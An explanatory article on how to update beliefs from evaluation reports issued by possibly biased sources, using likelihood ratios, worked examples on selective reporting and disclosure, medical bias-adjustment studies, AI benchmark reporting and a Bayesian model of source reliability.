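# How to update on evaluation reports from sources suspected of bias

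## What an evaluation report is evidence for

An evaluation report is a statement by a person or organization that a test of a system, product or claim had a certain result. Regulators, buyers and the public rely on such reports because they cannot run every test themselves, but the issuer (the source, or evaluator) often has a stake in the result. A reader who suspects bias has to decide how far to change their mind. Once they have put numbers on the suspicion, they can use probability theory to calculate the answer, which depends on one quantity, the likelihood ratio of the report.

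Language models now read evaluation reports too. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) used three language-model agents to grade the public documentation of 50 AI models. The agents marked each part as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, and settled disagreements by majority vote, at a total cost of less than $3. They graded how complete the documentation was, which is easier to judge than whether it was true.

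Most published results about AI models are hard to check because they come from a single source. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations had reported the same measurement, their figures differed by more than a 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Differences in set-up may explain some of this, but a reader can seldom tell, because 96.5% of the measurements lacked at least one of the details needed to repeat them. For measurements reported by both a developer and an outside party, the outside parties gave 16.6% of those details and the developers gave none.

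Suppose a reader is considering whether a system has a dangerous flaw. Based on similar systems, the reader gives H, the claim that it has one, a probability of 0.30. The reader then receives a report with the result "flaw" or "no flaw". The report might come from the developer, who wants to sell the system, from a public institute, which may need the developer's goodwill to get access to the system, or from a critic who has built a reputation on finding flaws.

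### The report and the fact

A reader of an evaluation report learns that the source reported a flaw, which does not establish that the flaw exists. Schum and Martin, in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, use separate symbols for an event and for a witness's testimony that it happened, and they attribute many difficulties in earlier work on credibility to a failure to distinguish the two. They call reasoning from testimony "cascaded" because it runs in stages, from the testimony to the event (the defendant was at the scene) and from the event to the matter at issue (the defendant is guilty). Similarly, the reader of a test report reasons from the report to the test result and from the test result to the flaw, and either step can fail. The evaluator may misreport the result of a test that worked, or accurately report a false alarm.

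Schum (2005) points out in *Thoughts About A Science Of Evidence* that a critic can insert a new link, and with it a new source of doubt, into any argument from evidence. But the reader can combine these links to reach a final belief. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009) show in *Argument Content and Argument Source* that the strength of a message and the reliability of its source combine into a single likelihood ratio, which is the probability of receiving the report if H is true divided by the probability of receiving it if H is false.

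Bayes' rule then fixes how far the reader should move. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation:

odds of H after the report = odds of H before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a positive result on a yes-or-no test is the test's true positive rate divided by its false positive rate (*Bayes' Theorem*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003).

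Suppose that a sound evaluator reports "flaw" for 80% of flawed systems and for 10% of systems that have no flaw. The ratio of a "flaw" report is 0.80/0.10, or 8. The reader began at 0.30, which is odds of 3 to 7, so the new odds are 24 to 7 and the new probability is 0.77. A report of "no flaw" has a ratio of 0.20/0.90, or about 0.22, and takes the reader from 0.30 down to 0.09. The same figures come out of a count of a hundred such systems:

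| | Evaluator reports "flaw" | Evaluator reports "no flaw" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems with the flaw | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Systems without it | 7 | 63 | 70 |
| Total | 31 | 69 | 100 |

Of the 31 systems the evaluator flags, 24 (77%) have the flaw, compared with 6 of the 69 it clears (9%).

Two readers can accept the same ratio and still end far apart, only because they started with different beliefs. Someone who began at 0.05 would also multiply the odds by 8 after a "flaw" report, and would arrive at 0.30, where the first reader started. Arguing about the ratio is useful because the evaluator's past results may settle it even when nothing settles the prior.

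People seem to understand, at least roughly, that the effect of evidence depends on both its content and its source. Hahn, Harris and Corner asked 97 sixth-form students how convinced a person should be by various arguments. One argument claimed that a drug was safe because either one experiment or fifty had found no side effects, which the speaker had read either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email. Strong evidence gained more from a reliable source than weak evidence did, as the multiplication predicts, although this interaction was small compared with the separate effects of source and evidence.

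### Error, lean, omission and falsehood

"Unreliable" covers several different faults, and they change the likelihood ratio in different ways.

Random errors weaken a report as evidence even though they favor neither result. Suppose the sound evaluator's clerk enters the wrong result in one report out of twenty, whichever way the test went. Flawed systems now get a "flaw" report 77% of the time instead of 80%, and systems without the flaw get one 14% of the time instead of 10%. The ratio drops from 8 to 5.5, and a "flaw" report raises the reader's probability of a flaw to 0.70 instead of 0.77. Most of the drop comes from the added false positives, because the evaluator correctly clears nine in ten systems without the flaw, and a clerical error turns any of those results into a "flaw" report.

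A lean is a tendency to report one result more often than the facts warrant. A critic who counts every ambiguous test transcript as a failure will report flaws in more of the flawed systems, but also in more of the sound ones. Schum and Martin describe this with two measures from signal detection theory, which are how well an observer can tell signal from noise and how readily the observer reports a signal. Lean affects the second measure. A completely sincere source can still have a lean. In Schum and Martin's example, a witness who is a close friend of the defendant may favour the defence without telling a single lie. A reader who knows the direction and size of a lean can correct for it.

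A source reports selectively when it chooses which results to publish by what they show. A developer might run ten tests and publish only the eight that the system passed. Every statement in the report could be true, so checking them one by one would not expose the problem. Schum and Martin argue that a failure to produce evidence can be as informative as testimony on the same point. Readers can weigh a gap as they would a report, by comparing how probable the omission is if the system has the flaw with how probable it is if the system does not. Often the two probabilities are close. Mamirov and colleagues found that tests for deceptive behaviour were among the worst gaps in the documentation they scored. They attribute patchy documentation to cost, commercial secrecy, competing standards and poor coordination between teams, as well as to weak accountability, so a developer with nothing to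 hide may well omit the same results.

A source lies when it deliberately reports something other than what it found. Hahn and colleagues note that when we take a speaker for a liar, we should think the opposite of what the speaker tells us more likely. That holds for a liar who inverts the truth, such as an evaluator who reports "flaw" for 10% of flawed systems and 80% of sound ones. Such a source is anti-reliable, meaning that its reports are evidence for the opposite of what they state. A "flaw" report from it has a likelihood ratio of 1/8 and should lower the reader's belief that the system is flawed from 0.30 to 0.05. Most suspected liars are more like a developer who would announce "no flaw" whatever the tests showed. This developer lies on some occasions and tells the truth on others, and the reader can't tell which from the announcement alone.

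### Competence and honesty

A source's reliability depends on whether it can find out the truth and whether it is willing to tell it. *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2020) calls these qualities expertise and trustworthiness and treats them as independent. Its example is a carpenter who knows a lot about wood but may recommend the wrong kind if she has a surplus of it to sell.

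An evaluator can easily have good access without being honest, or the reverse. A developer usually has the best access to its own system, including internal records that outsiders can't see, but it also has the most to lose from a bad result. An outside critic may be scrupulously honest but have only the public version of the product to work with. Schum complains of intelligence documents that offer "had good access" as the reason to believe a source. Access helps establish whether a source was in a position to know, but not whether the source is telling the truth.

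Schum also divides a witness's credibility into three questions: whether she believes what she reports, whether she formed that belief from the evidence or from what she expected or wanted, and how good her senses were at the time. He reports that he searched more than fifty treatises on evidence law, found 24 questions that lawyers use to attack or support a witness, and could place every one under these three headings. A simple contrast between competence and honesty tends to miss the second heading. An engineer who expects her company's system to be safe, and reads an unclear log as a pass for that reason, believes what she writes. She isn't lying, but her sincerity is not proof that the log was clear.

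### Reports that should move nobody

If a source would issue the same report with the same probability whether or not the system had the flaw, the likelihood ratio is 1. The report then leaves the odds unchanged, so the reader should stay at 0.30. This applies to the developer who always announces "no flaw", an evaluator who tosses a coin, and an honest laboratory whose test is too weak ever to trigger the flaw, despite their different motives.

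A high detection rate does not by itself make a source's reports informative. If a critic reports "flaw" for 95% of flawed systems and also for 95% of sound ones, that report is no evidence that a system is flawed.

If the developer would announce "no flaw" whether or not the system had one, the announcement is not evidence of safety or danger. A reader who distrusts the developer for this reason is justified in ignoring the report, but not in concluding that the system is probably dangerous. To treat the report as evidence of a flaw, the reader needs grounds for thinking that the source makes this announcement more often when it is false.

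### What a reader can expect before reading

The reader can work out the possible effects of the sound evaluator's report before it arrives. There is a 31% chance of a "flaw" report, which would raise the reader's belief to 0.77, and a 69% chance of a "no flaw" report, which would lower it to 0.09. The average of these two beliefs, weighted by their chances, is 0.30, which is the reader's present belief. Probability theorists call this the martingale property, meaning that a reader's expected later belief must equal their present belief. It follows from an identity that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as an elementary consequence of the definition of conditional probability.

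The property allows large changes of mind but rules out a change whose direction the reader could have predicted. Suppose a reader accepts the sound evaluator's "no flaw" reports in full, and so drops from 0.30 to 0.09 on receiving one, but finds a reason to dismiss every "flaw" report and stays at 0.30. Before seeing the report, this reader can expect to end up at about 0.15 on average, so their belief in the flaw is due to fall by half before they have learned anything. If "no flaw" from a source counts against H, "flaw" from the same source has to count in its favour, though the two moves can differ in size. For the sound evaluator's reports, the upward move should be more than twice as large as the downward one, because the reader thinks a "flaw" report is less likely.

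What a reader "should" believe here means what coherence requires. The reader's belief after the report must fit the probabilities they held before it, including the probabilities of the various reports the source might issue. On the subjectivist view set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia, a report is evidence for a claim only relative to someone's probabilities. A discount is how much less a reader changes their belief than they would if they fully trusted the source. It is warranted in this sense when it follows from the reader's own view of how the source reports.

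That view can be coherent and still be inaccurate. Suppose a reader assumes a developer has the sound evaluator's rates of 80% and 10%, but the developer actually reports "no flaw" for 95% of all systems, flawed or not. After each "no flaw" report, the reader lowers the probability of a flaw to 0.09. The arithmetic is correct, yet 30% of the systems the developer clears have the flaw. A reader can also be coherent and wrong in the opposite direction. If they are convinced that a careful public institute invents its results, they will assign its reports a likelihood ratio of 1 and learn nothing from them, however good the reports are. To find out which rates are right, someone has to compare the source's reports with what the systems turned out to do.

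## Discounting for a known lean and for results left out

A lean weakens one of a source's two possible reports and can leave the other at full strength. Suppose a developer checks its own systems with the sound evaluator's test, which flags 80% of flawed systems and 10% of sound ones, but reports half of the "flaw" results as "no flaw". Flawed systems now get a "flaw" report 40% of the time and sound systems 5% of the time. Both rates have halved, so the likelihood ratio of a "flaw" report is still 8, and the report still raises the reader's probability of a flaw from 0.30 to 0.77.

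A "no flaw" report from the developer is weaker evidence than one from the sound evaluator, because the developer sometimes reports "no flaw" after getting a "flaw" result. The developer reports "no flaw" for 60% of flawed systems and 95% of sound ones, a ratio of 0.63. Its report lowers the reader's probability of a flaw from 0.30 to 0.21, while the same report from the sound evaluator lowers it to 0.09.

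A hostile critic might run the same test but report half of the clean results as "flaw". Flawed systems then get a "flaw" report 90% of the time and sound systems 55% of the time. That gives a likelihood ratio of 1.64, so a "flaw" report raises the reader's probability of a flaw only to 0.41. But the critic reports "no flaw" half as often as the sound evaluator does, both for flawed systems and for sound ones, so a "no flaw" report is equally strong evidence from either source.

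| Source | Ratio of "flaw" | Belief after "flaw" | Ratio of "no flaw" | Belief after "no flaw" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound evaluator | 8 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Developer that hides half its "flaw" results | 8 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.21 |
| Critic who turns half the clean results into "flaw" | 1.64 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.09 |

A reader who knows the direction of a lean should therefore discount only the reports that the lean favors. Discounting everything the developer published would lose information from its "flaw" reports. Even if the developer hid 90% of its "flaw" results, a "flaw" report would still have a likelihood ratio of 8, though the reader would see one for about 3% of systems instead of 31%. A "no flaw" report would lower the reader's probability of a flaw only from 0.30 to 0.28.

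### Reports against interest

A report against interest is one its source would have preferred not to make, such as a developer's report of a flaw or a hostile critic's report of no flaw. In the example, such a report is much stronger evidence than the opposite report from the same source, but no stronger than the same report from the sound evaluator.

An admission can be stronger evidence if the source's reluctance to make it leads the source to check more carefully. Suppose the developer runs the test a second time if the first finds a flaw, and admits the flaw only if both tests find it. If the errors of the two tests are independent, the developer will admit a flaw for 64% of flawed systems and 1% of sound ones. The likelihood ratio is 64, so an admission raises the reader's probability of a flaw from 0.30 to 0.96.

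An admission is weaker evidence if the developer hides real flaws more often than false alarms, which it might do because it can refute the false alarms later. The ratio stayed at 8 only because the developer hid both at the same rate. If it instead hides three quarters of the real flaws it finds and a quarter of the false alarms, a "flaw" report has a ratio of 2.7 and raises the reader's probability of a flaw to 0.53.

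Some admissions are staged, as when a developer announces a small flaw it has already fixed so that readers will believe its other reports. Suppose the developer that hides half its "flaw" results also turns one in ten of its planned "no flaw" reports into a staged admission. The likelihood ratio of a "flaw" report falls from 8 to 3.2, and the reader's probability that the system has a flaw rises only to 0.58 instead of 0.77. A little staging has a large effect because most systems are sound and the developer otherwise rarely admits a flaw, so staged admissions make up a large share of the total.

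The reader also has to be right about what the source wants. A developer might welcome a report that its system is dangerously capable, because customers and investors could take the danger as a sign of power. The reader should discount that developer's claim that its system could be misused, because the claim is closer to advertising than to an admission of fault.

### Correcting a score for bias

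Many evaluation reports give a score instead of a yes-or-no result. A simple model of such a report is:

reported score = true value + bias + sampling error

Sampling error comes from the chance selection of test questions, and it shrinks as the test gets longer. Bias is the average error that would remain in the source's scores even if the test were endless.

Suppose the reader expects a system of this type to have a true score of about 70, with a standard deviation (sd, the typical distance from the average) of 10. The developer reports 90. Given the length of the test, the sampling error has an sd of 2. The reader thinks the developer's scores run about 5 points high, with an sd of 5 for that bias.

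The reader first subtracts the expected bias, which leaves 85. The uncertainty in this corrected score comes from the bias and the sampling error, whose variances (squared standard deviations) add up to 5² + 2² = 29. The variance of the reader's prior belief is 10² = 100. If all the uncertainties follow the normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the reader should move from 70 towards 85 by a fraction of 100/(100 + 29), or 0.78. The new estimate is about 82, with a standard deviation of 4.7.

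A reader who fully trusted the developer would have arrived at 89, and one who knew the bias was exactly 5 points would have arrived at 84, both with an sd of 2. So of the total discount of between 7 and 8 points, about 5 come from the expected size of the bias and nearly 3 from uncertainty about its size. Readers who only subtract a standard amount for "developer optimism" ignore this uncertainty and end up too confident.

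The developer can't fix this with a longer test. Unlimited questions would eliminate the sampling error, but the reader's estimate would still be 82 and its sd would fall only from 4.7 to about 4.5. To get a more precise estimate, the reader needs to learn more about the bias.

### Bias adjustment in medical research

Statisticians have developed this kind of correction for combining medical studies. *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2009) applied it to eight studies of routine anti-D injections during pregnancy, which are meant to stop Rhesus-negative women from developing antibodies that could harm a later baby. Only one study was a randomized trial, and several compared treated women with women who had given birth in earlier years.

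A study can have internal bias, which comes from faults in how researchers carried it out, external bias, which comes from a mismatch between the question it addressed and the one the reader wants answered, or both. A trial that gives a different dose from the one a health service plans to use has an external bias, even if its staff did everything right.

Four assessors, who were the paper's own authors, checked each study against a list of possible faults. For most faults, they asked what effect the study would have appeared to find if the treatment did nothing. Each assessor marked a range they thought was twice as likely to contain the answer as to miss it. For faults that stretch or shrink a real effect, such as a higher dose, they estimated a proportional change instead. From the ranges, they calculated an average and a spread for each bias, then used these to shift each study's result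 and widen its margin of error.

Before the correction, the combined odds ratio was 0.28 (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.46), meaning that the odds of developing the antibodies were 72% lower with the injections. After the correction, it was 0.25 (0.11 to 0.56). The estimated benefit grew by about 10%, so a reader who assumed that bias had inflated it would have corrected in the wrong direction. Some of the biases had exaggerated the benefit and others had diluted it, so they partly cancelled in the estimate, but each added uncertainty, and the variance almost tripled.

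The largest study lost the most information, because the first stage of the correction nearly doubled its standard error and left it about as informative as a study with a quarter as many cases. A large study has little sampling error, so most of its uncertainty comes from doubts about bias, as with the developer's score of 90.

Turner and colleagues insist that assessors should not judge the size of these biases from the results, which a third party would ideally hide from them. The calculation treats the bias estimate and the reported result as independent, and they aren't if an assessor raises the estimate after seeing a surprising number. The reader of an evaluation report can follow the same rule by writing down the expected bias before looking at the score.

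*A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* describes a simpler scheme, by Spiegelhalter and Best, that weights studies by design alone, giving randomized trials a weight of 1, studies of patient registries 0.5 and series of individual cases 0.2. These weights reduce the influence of a weak study but don't correct for the direction of its bias. *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta‐analysis* describes another, which treats trials at low risk of bias as unbiased and adds a bias term only to the others. This method needs some trustworthy trials as a reference, and the reader of a single developer's report doesn't have any.

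These corrections depend on judgment, although the four assessors' opinions, used separately, gave similar odds ratios, between 0.25 and 0.31. They also take time. Each study took each assessor about two hours, and the checklist took one person another three. Turner and colleagues did not address unpublished studies and results, a problem they say analysts should confront first.

### Two scores for one model

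External bias alone can produce a large gap between two scores, without any dishonesty. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that a player has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with one harness (the software that connects a model to a test) and 99.9% with another.

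With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it keeps. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter harness to measure how well a model does with the memory features its provider designed for it.

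ARC Prize measured and published both scores, and OpenAI used the higher one, 99.9%, in its announcement, *GPT‑6 Astra*. The 37-point gap between that score and the 62.7% therefore does not show that OpenAI inflated its result. The size and even the sign of the bias depend on the reader's question, because 99.9% is too high for comparing Astra with other companies' models on equal terms, while 62.7% is too low for a customer who will use OpenAI's memory features.

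No fixed correction would convert one score into the other. ARC Prize tested the model at six levels of reasoning effort, and the gap between the harnesses ranged from about 36 points at the highest level to about 80 at the "low" level.

Mixing the two conditions misleads people. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including The Next Web itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The earlier model had used the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. Both scores in the comparison were accurate, but it made a gain of 55 points look like one of 92.

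### Results left out

Each of ARC Prize's two headline scores was also the highest from six effort levels. That choice mattered little for the Provider Adapter, whose scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%, and more for the Standard harness, whose scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. Readers can check this because ARC Prize published all twelve scores. When a source publishes only its best result, readers have to work out how the selection changes the likelihood ratio.

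Suppose a critic tests a system up to five times and publishes "flaw" if any attempt flags it. Each independent attempt flags 80% of flawed systems and 10% of sound ones. The chance of at least one flag in five attempts is 99.97% for a flawed system (1 − 0.2⁵) and 41% for a sound one (1 − 0.9⁵). The published report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2.4, compared with 8 for a single attempt, and raises a reader's probability that the system is flawed from 0.30 to 0.51 instead of 0.77.

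| Attempts the critic allows | Ratio of a published "flaw" | Belief after reading it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 1.1 | 0.33 |

A developer can also report clean results selectively. If it makes five attempts and publishes "no flaw" whenever at least one comes out clean, 67% of flawed systems will pass, along with nearly all sound ones. Such a report should lower the reader's probability of a flaw only from 0.30 to 0.22.

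Repeating a test does less damage if its errors tend to recur. A fault that makes the test flag a sound system once may make it flag that system every time, so further attempts would create few new false alarms. The table shows the worst case in this respect.

The number of attempts can even reverse what a result means. Suppose the critic publishes all five results, one "flaw" and four "no flaw". A flawed system would rarely pass four times out of five, so this record has a ratio of about 0.02 and lowers the reader's probability of a flaw from 0.30 to less than 0.01. If a critic known to allow five attempts had published only the "flaw" result, the probability would have risen to 0.51.

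Readers usually don't know how many attempts the critic made. They should average the probability of the report over the possible numbers of attempts, separately for flawed and sound systems, and then take the ratio. A reader who thinks one attempt and five are equally likely should expect a published "flaw" report for 90% of flawed systems and 25% of sound ones. The ratio is 3.5, and the probability of a flaw after the report is 0.60. Averaging the two ratios, 8 and 2.4, would give 5.2, which is too high because a critic who tries five times publishes more "flaw" reports and so accounts for more of the ones that readers see.

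### When silence is evidence

The developer at the start of this section reported "no flaw" in place of the "flaw" results it hid. Suppose it publishes nothing in those cases instead. Its "no flaw" reports then regain their full force, because none of them conceals a "flaw" result. The developer stays silent for 40% of flawed systems and 5% of sound ones, a ratio of 8, so for a reader who knows that it ran the test, silence is as strong evidence of a flaw as a "flaw" report.

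In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), the economist Paul Milgrom considered a seller who knows a product's quality and can withhold information but cannot lie, because buyers can check whatever the seller discloses. He showed that if buyers are suspicious enough, the seller ends up disclosing everything.

Suppose developers' test scores are equally likely to be 50, 60, 70, 80 or 90. If nobody published, readers would expect a score of 70 from each developer, so the developers with 80 and 90 would gain by publishing. Readers would then know that a silent developer had 50, 60 or 70, and would expect 60. The developer with 70 would now gain by publishing, which would lower the average among those still silent to 55. The developer with 60 would publish next, and after that silence could only mean 50. Readers would learn every score without a law requiring disclosure.

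Paul Milgrom and John Roberts argue in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986) that, to reach the right decision, a reader facing a single interested party needs to know what that party wants and what kind of information it has, and has to assume the worst about anything missing. A less sophisticated reader may still reach the right decision if there are several parties with opposed interests, because one side often wants to publish what another wants to hide. But the opposing side must have the information, and an outside critic who would gladly publish a developer's failed internal tests usually can't see them.

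The argument fails if a silent developer might have nothing to publish. Suppose only half of the developers have run the test, and the reader can't tell which. Those who haven't would average 70 if they did. The developers with 50 and 60 can now pass as untested, and the reader should expect a score of about 66 from a silent developer. That is higher than either would get by publishing, so they stay silent. The developer with 70 still does better by publishing.

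In the yes-or-no case, silence is also weaker evidence when the reader doesn't know whether a test took place. If a developer tests only half of its systems and never publishes a "flaw" result, it will be silent about 90% of the flawed systems and 55% of the sound ones. The likelihood ratio is 1.64, which raises the reader's probability of a flaw from 0.30 to 0.41. A public register of tests that developers had started would show which systems had been tested, and silence about one of those systems would have a ratio of 8.

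A developer with a decent but unremarkable score may also decide not to publish because it isn't worth the staff time or because the details would help competitors. The developers who don't publish will then include some with nothing to hide. And if readers can't check what a developer discloses, a developer with a score of 50 can claim 90, so readers no longer have a reason to treat silence as the worst case.

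### Where an estimate of lean can come from

All of these calculations need a numerical estimate of the evaluator's lean. A reader who can't check the evaluator's past reports can start from how similar sources have behaved, and medical research has the most evidence on this.

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, drew on 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the first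 figure and low for the second. The four papers available on harms were too few to show whether sponsorship affected those results.

The reviewers found no clear difference in methods between sponsored and other studies on most of the standard checks, and sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping patients or staff from knowing who gets which treatment. The reviewers conclude that there is an industry bias that these checks can't detect. They also found that the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their results less often, so a reader can avoid some of the lean by reading the results and skipping the conclusions.

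The figure of 1.27 compares two kinds of sponsor, not products that work with products that don't, so it is not a likelihood ratio. If, purely for illustration, the same figure applied to "no flaw" reports, the developer would clear about 88% of systems, compared with the sound evaluator's 69%. One explanation is that the developer hides about 60% of its "flaw" results. Its "no flaw" report would then lower the reader's probability of a flaw only from 0.30 to 0.23. Another is that the developer has no lean and makes better systems, of which only about 3% are flawed. The reader's starting point of 0.30 would then be much too high for this developer, and its reports would deserve full weight. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing different parties' reports on the same systems.

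Leans also differ between fields. Katan (2007), in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, discusses an analysis by Lesser and colleagues of research on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. None of the 16 intervention studies funded entirely by industry reported an unfavorable result, compared with 7 of the 19 with mixed or no industry funding. These numbers are small enough that, even if 17% of sponsored studies had unfavorable results, a set of 16 would include none about once in twenty times. For systematic reviews, which summarize other people's studies, Hansen, Lundh and colleagues (2019), in *Financial conflicts of interest in systematic reviews*, could not tell whether review authors' financial ties were associated with the results.

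Researchers have counted industry ties in AI research, but there is much less evidence about how those ties affect results. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) examined 58,687 papers on language processing and found that 27.65% had at least one author from a company. The share for 2024 alone was over a third. They did not check whether the papers' findings favored the companies.

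Readers often can't see a source's ties to a company. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) searched public records for links between four technology companies and the researchers who wrote 295 papers in leading journals. They found recent funding, collaboration or employment for 49% of the papers, but only 20% of the papers disclosed a link. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had such a link. They also point out that a company can bias a field without influencing any individual study, by funding researchers whose topics and methods already tend to produce results it likes. Checking each study for misconduct would not reveal that kind of bias.

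### How physicians discount industry funding

Physicians regularly have to decide how far to trust a drug trial that the manufacturer paid for. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) tested how they do this by giving 269 American internists summaries of invented trials of three invented drugs. Each physician read three summaries, according to The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*. The researchers varied the trials' rigor across three levels. They also varied the funding disclosure, which named a large drug company, named the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) or was left out.

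The physicians recognized the differences in rigor and had more confidence in the more rigorous trials. At the same level of rigor, they found industry-funded trials less credible and were less willing to prescribe the drugs those trials tested. NEJM Clinician reports that NIH funding inspired the most confidence of the three.

According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Clinical Research* (2012), the finding worried the researchers, who thought that a trial's credibility should depend mainly on its methods and not on who paid for it. But a reader who sees only a summary can't detect withheld data, unpublished trials or ghostwritten papers. The Incidental Economist argues that if these are more common in industry-funded research, it is rational to trust such research less, although nobody can say precisely how much less. Cochrane later found that standard checks of methods did not explain the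 industry's favorable results, which supports the physicians on this point but doesn't show whether their discount was the right size.

The physicians in this experiment may have been unusually alert to funding because they knew that the trials were invented and that the study was about funding disclosures (*Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians*, NEJM, 2012). Two other experiments concealed their purpose and found much smaller effects. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (2014), Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues showed 354 French general practitioners summaries of real industry-funded trials, all with favorable conclusions. On a scale from 0 to 10, naming the funder changed their confidence by 0.2 points, and naming the authors' financial ties as well changed it by −0.4. Neither change was statistically significant, but the researchers had designed the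 experiment to detect only a large effect.

Only the third experiment varied the result as well as the funding, so it can show whether readers discount in one direction. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019) asked Dutch psychiatrists to rate a summary of an invented drug trial. Some versions disclosed industry funding and others did not. In some the new drug beat the existing one, and in others it only equalled it and had important side effects. If the psychiatrists had applied the one-sided discount, disclosure would have lowered the credibility of the favorable result but not of the unfavorable one.

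The 393 valid responses showed no such pattern (p = 0.99 for the interaction). Average credibility was 4.64 out of 10 with the disclosure and 4.76 without it. The psychiatrists rated the favorable result less credible than the unfavorable one (4.29 against 5.10), but the gap was just as large when the summary disclosed no industry funding. They may have assumed that favorable results are more likely to be published whoever pays for the research, which would justify some discount in both cases.

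It would not explain why the funding made no difference. The same psychiatrists later gave an average rating of 8.0 out of 10 to the statement that a drug company can influence a study's results. Given that view, they should have trusted a favorable result less when industry funded it. The summary had other obvious weaknesses, including a small sample and no blinding, which may have lowered its credibility so much that industry funding could hardly lower it further.

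## Updating on the claim and the source together

The calculations so far held the reader's view of the source fixed, so the report could change only their view of the system. Most reports should change both. Suppose an unfamiliar evaluator announces that a system has a dangerous flaw, which the reader had thought very unlikely. The system may be flawed, or the evaluator may announce flaws carelessly. The announcement makes both more likely, and the reader has to work out by how much.

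*Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) describes two ways to estimate how reliable a source is. In outcome-based estimation, the reader compares the source's earlier reports with what turned out to be true. In expectation-based estimation, the reader compares a report with what they already believe, while the truth is unknown. Joint updating, which means revising belief in the claim and trust in the source from the same report, is expectation-based. It is most useful when the source has no track record to check.

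### How a report links the claim to the source

The problem has three variables: whether the system has the flaw, whether the source is reliable, and what the source reports. In a Bayesian network, one arrow would run from the flaw to the report and another from reliability to the report, because both influence what the source says. No arrow would connect the flaw with reliability, because the two are independent before the reader sees a report. If the reader learned only that the source was reliable, the probability of a flaw would stay at 0.30.

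Once the source has reported "flaw", the reader's belief in the flaw and their trust in the source are no longer independent. Learning that the source is reliable would make the flaw much more probable, and learning that it picks its answers at random would return the probability of the flaw to 0.30.

The independence assumption can also be wrong. A careless developer may be more likely both to build a flawed system and to test it badly. In that case, a "no flaw" report is weaker evidence of safety than the simple network implies, because flawed systems tend to get less reliable tests.

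### The Bovens and Hartmann model

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann built the best-known model of this network. Their paper *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (2002) applied it to scientific instruments, and their book *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) extended it to witnesses. In the model, a source is either reliable and always reports the truth, or unreliable and reports "flaw" with the same probability whether or not the flaw exists. Bovens and Hartmann call the unreliable source a randomizer.

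Few real evaluators report at random, but Merdes and colleagues defend the randomizer as a way to represent ignorance, since a reader seldom knows what would produce an unknown source's reports if it were unreliable.

Let h be the reader's probability of a flaw before the report, t their trust in the source, and a the rate at which a random source reports "flaw". After a "flaw" report:

belief in the flaw = h × (t + (1 − t) × a) / (h × t + (1 − t) × a)

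trust in the source = h × t / (h × t + (1 − t) × a)

Both formulas divide by the total probability of a "flaw" report. Such a report can come from a reliable source looking at a flawed system (h × t) or from a random source looking at any system ((1 − t) × a).

Suppose the reader's trust is 0.60 and a random source would report "flaw" half the time. With the usual prior of 0.30, a hundred such cases would divide as follows:

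| | Source reports "flaw" | Source reports "no flaw" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable source, flawed system | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Reliable source, sound system | 0 | 42 | 42 |
| Random source, flawed system | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Random source, sound system | 14 | 14 | 28 |
| Total | 38 | 62 | 100 |

Of the 38 "flaw" reports, 24 concern flawed systems and 18 come from reliable sources. A "flaw" report therefore raises the reader's belief in the flaw from 0.30 to 0.63 and lowers their trust in the source from 0.60 to 0.47. A "no flaw" report would lower belief to 0.10 and raise trust to 0.68. The martingale property also holds for trust, since its two possible values, weighted by the chances of the two reports, average 0.60.

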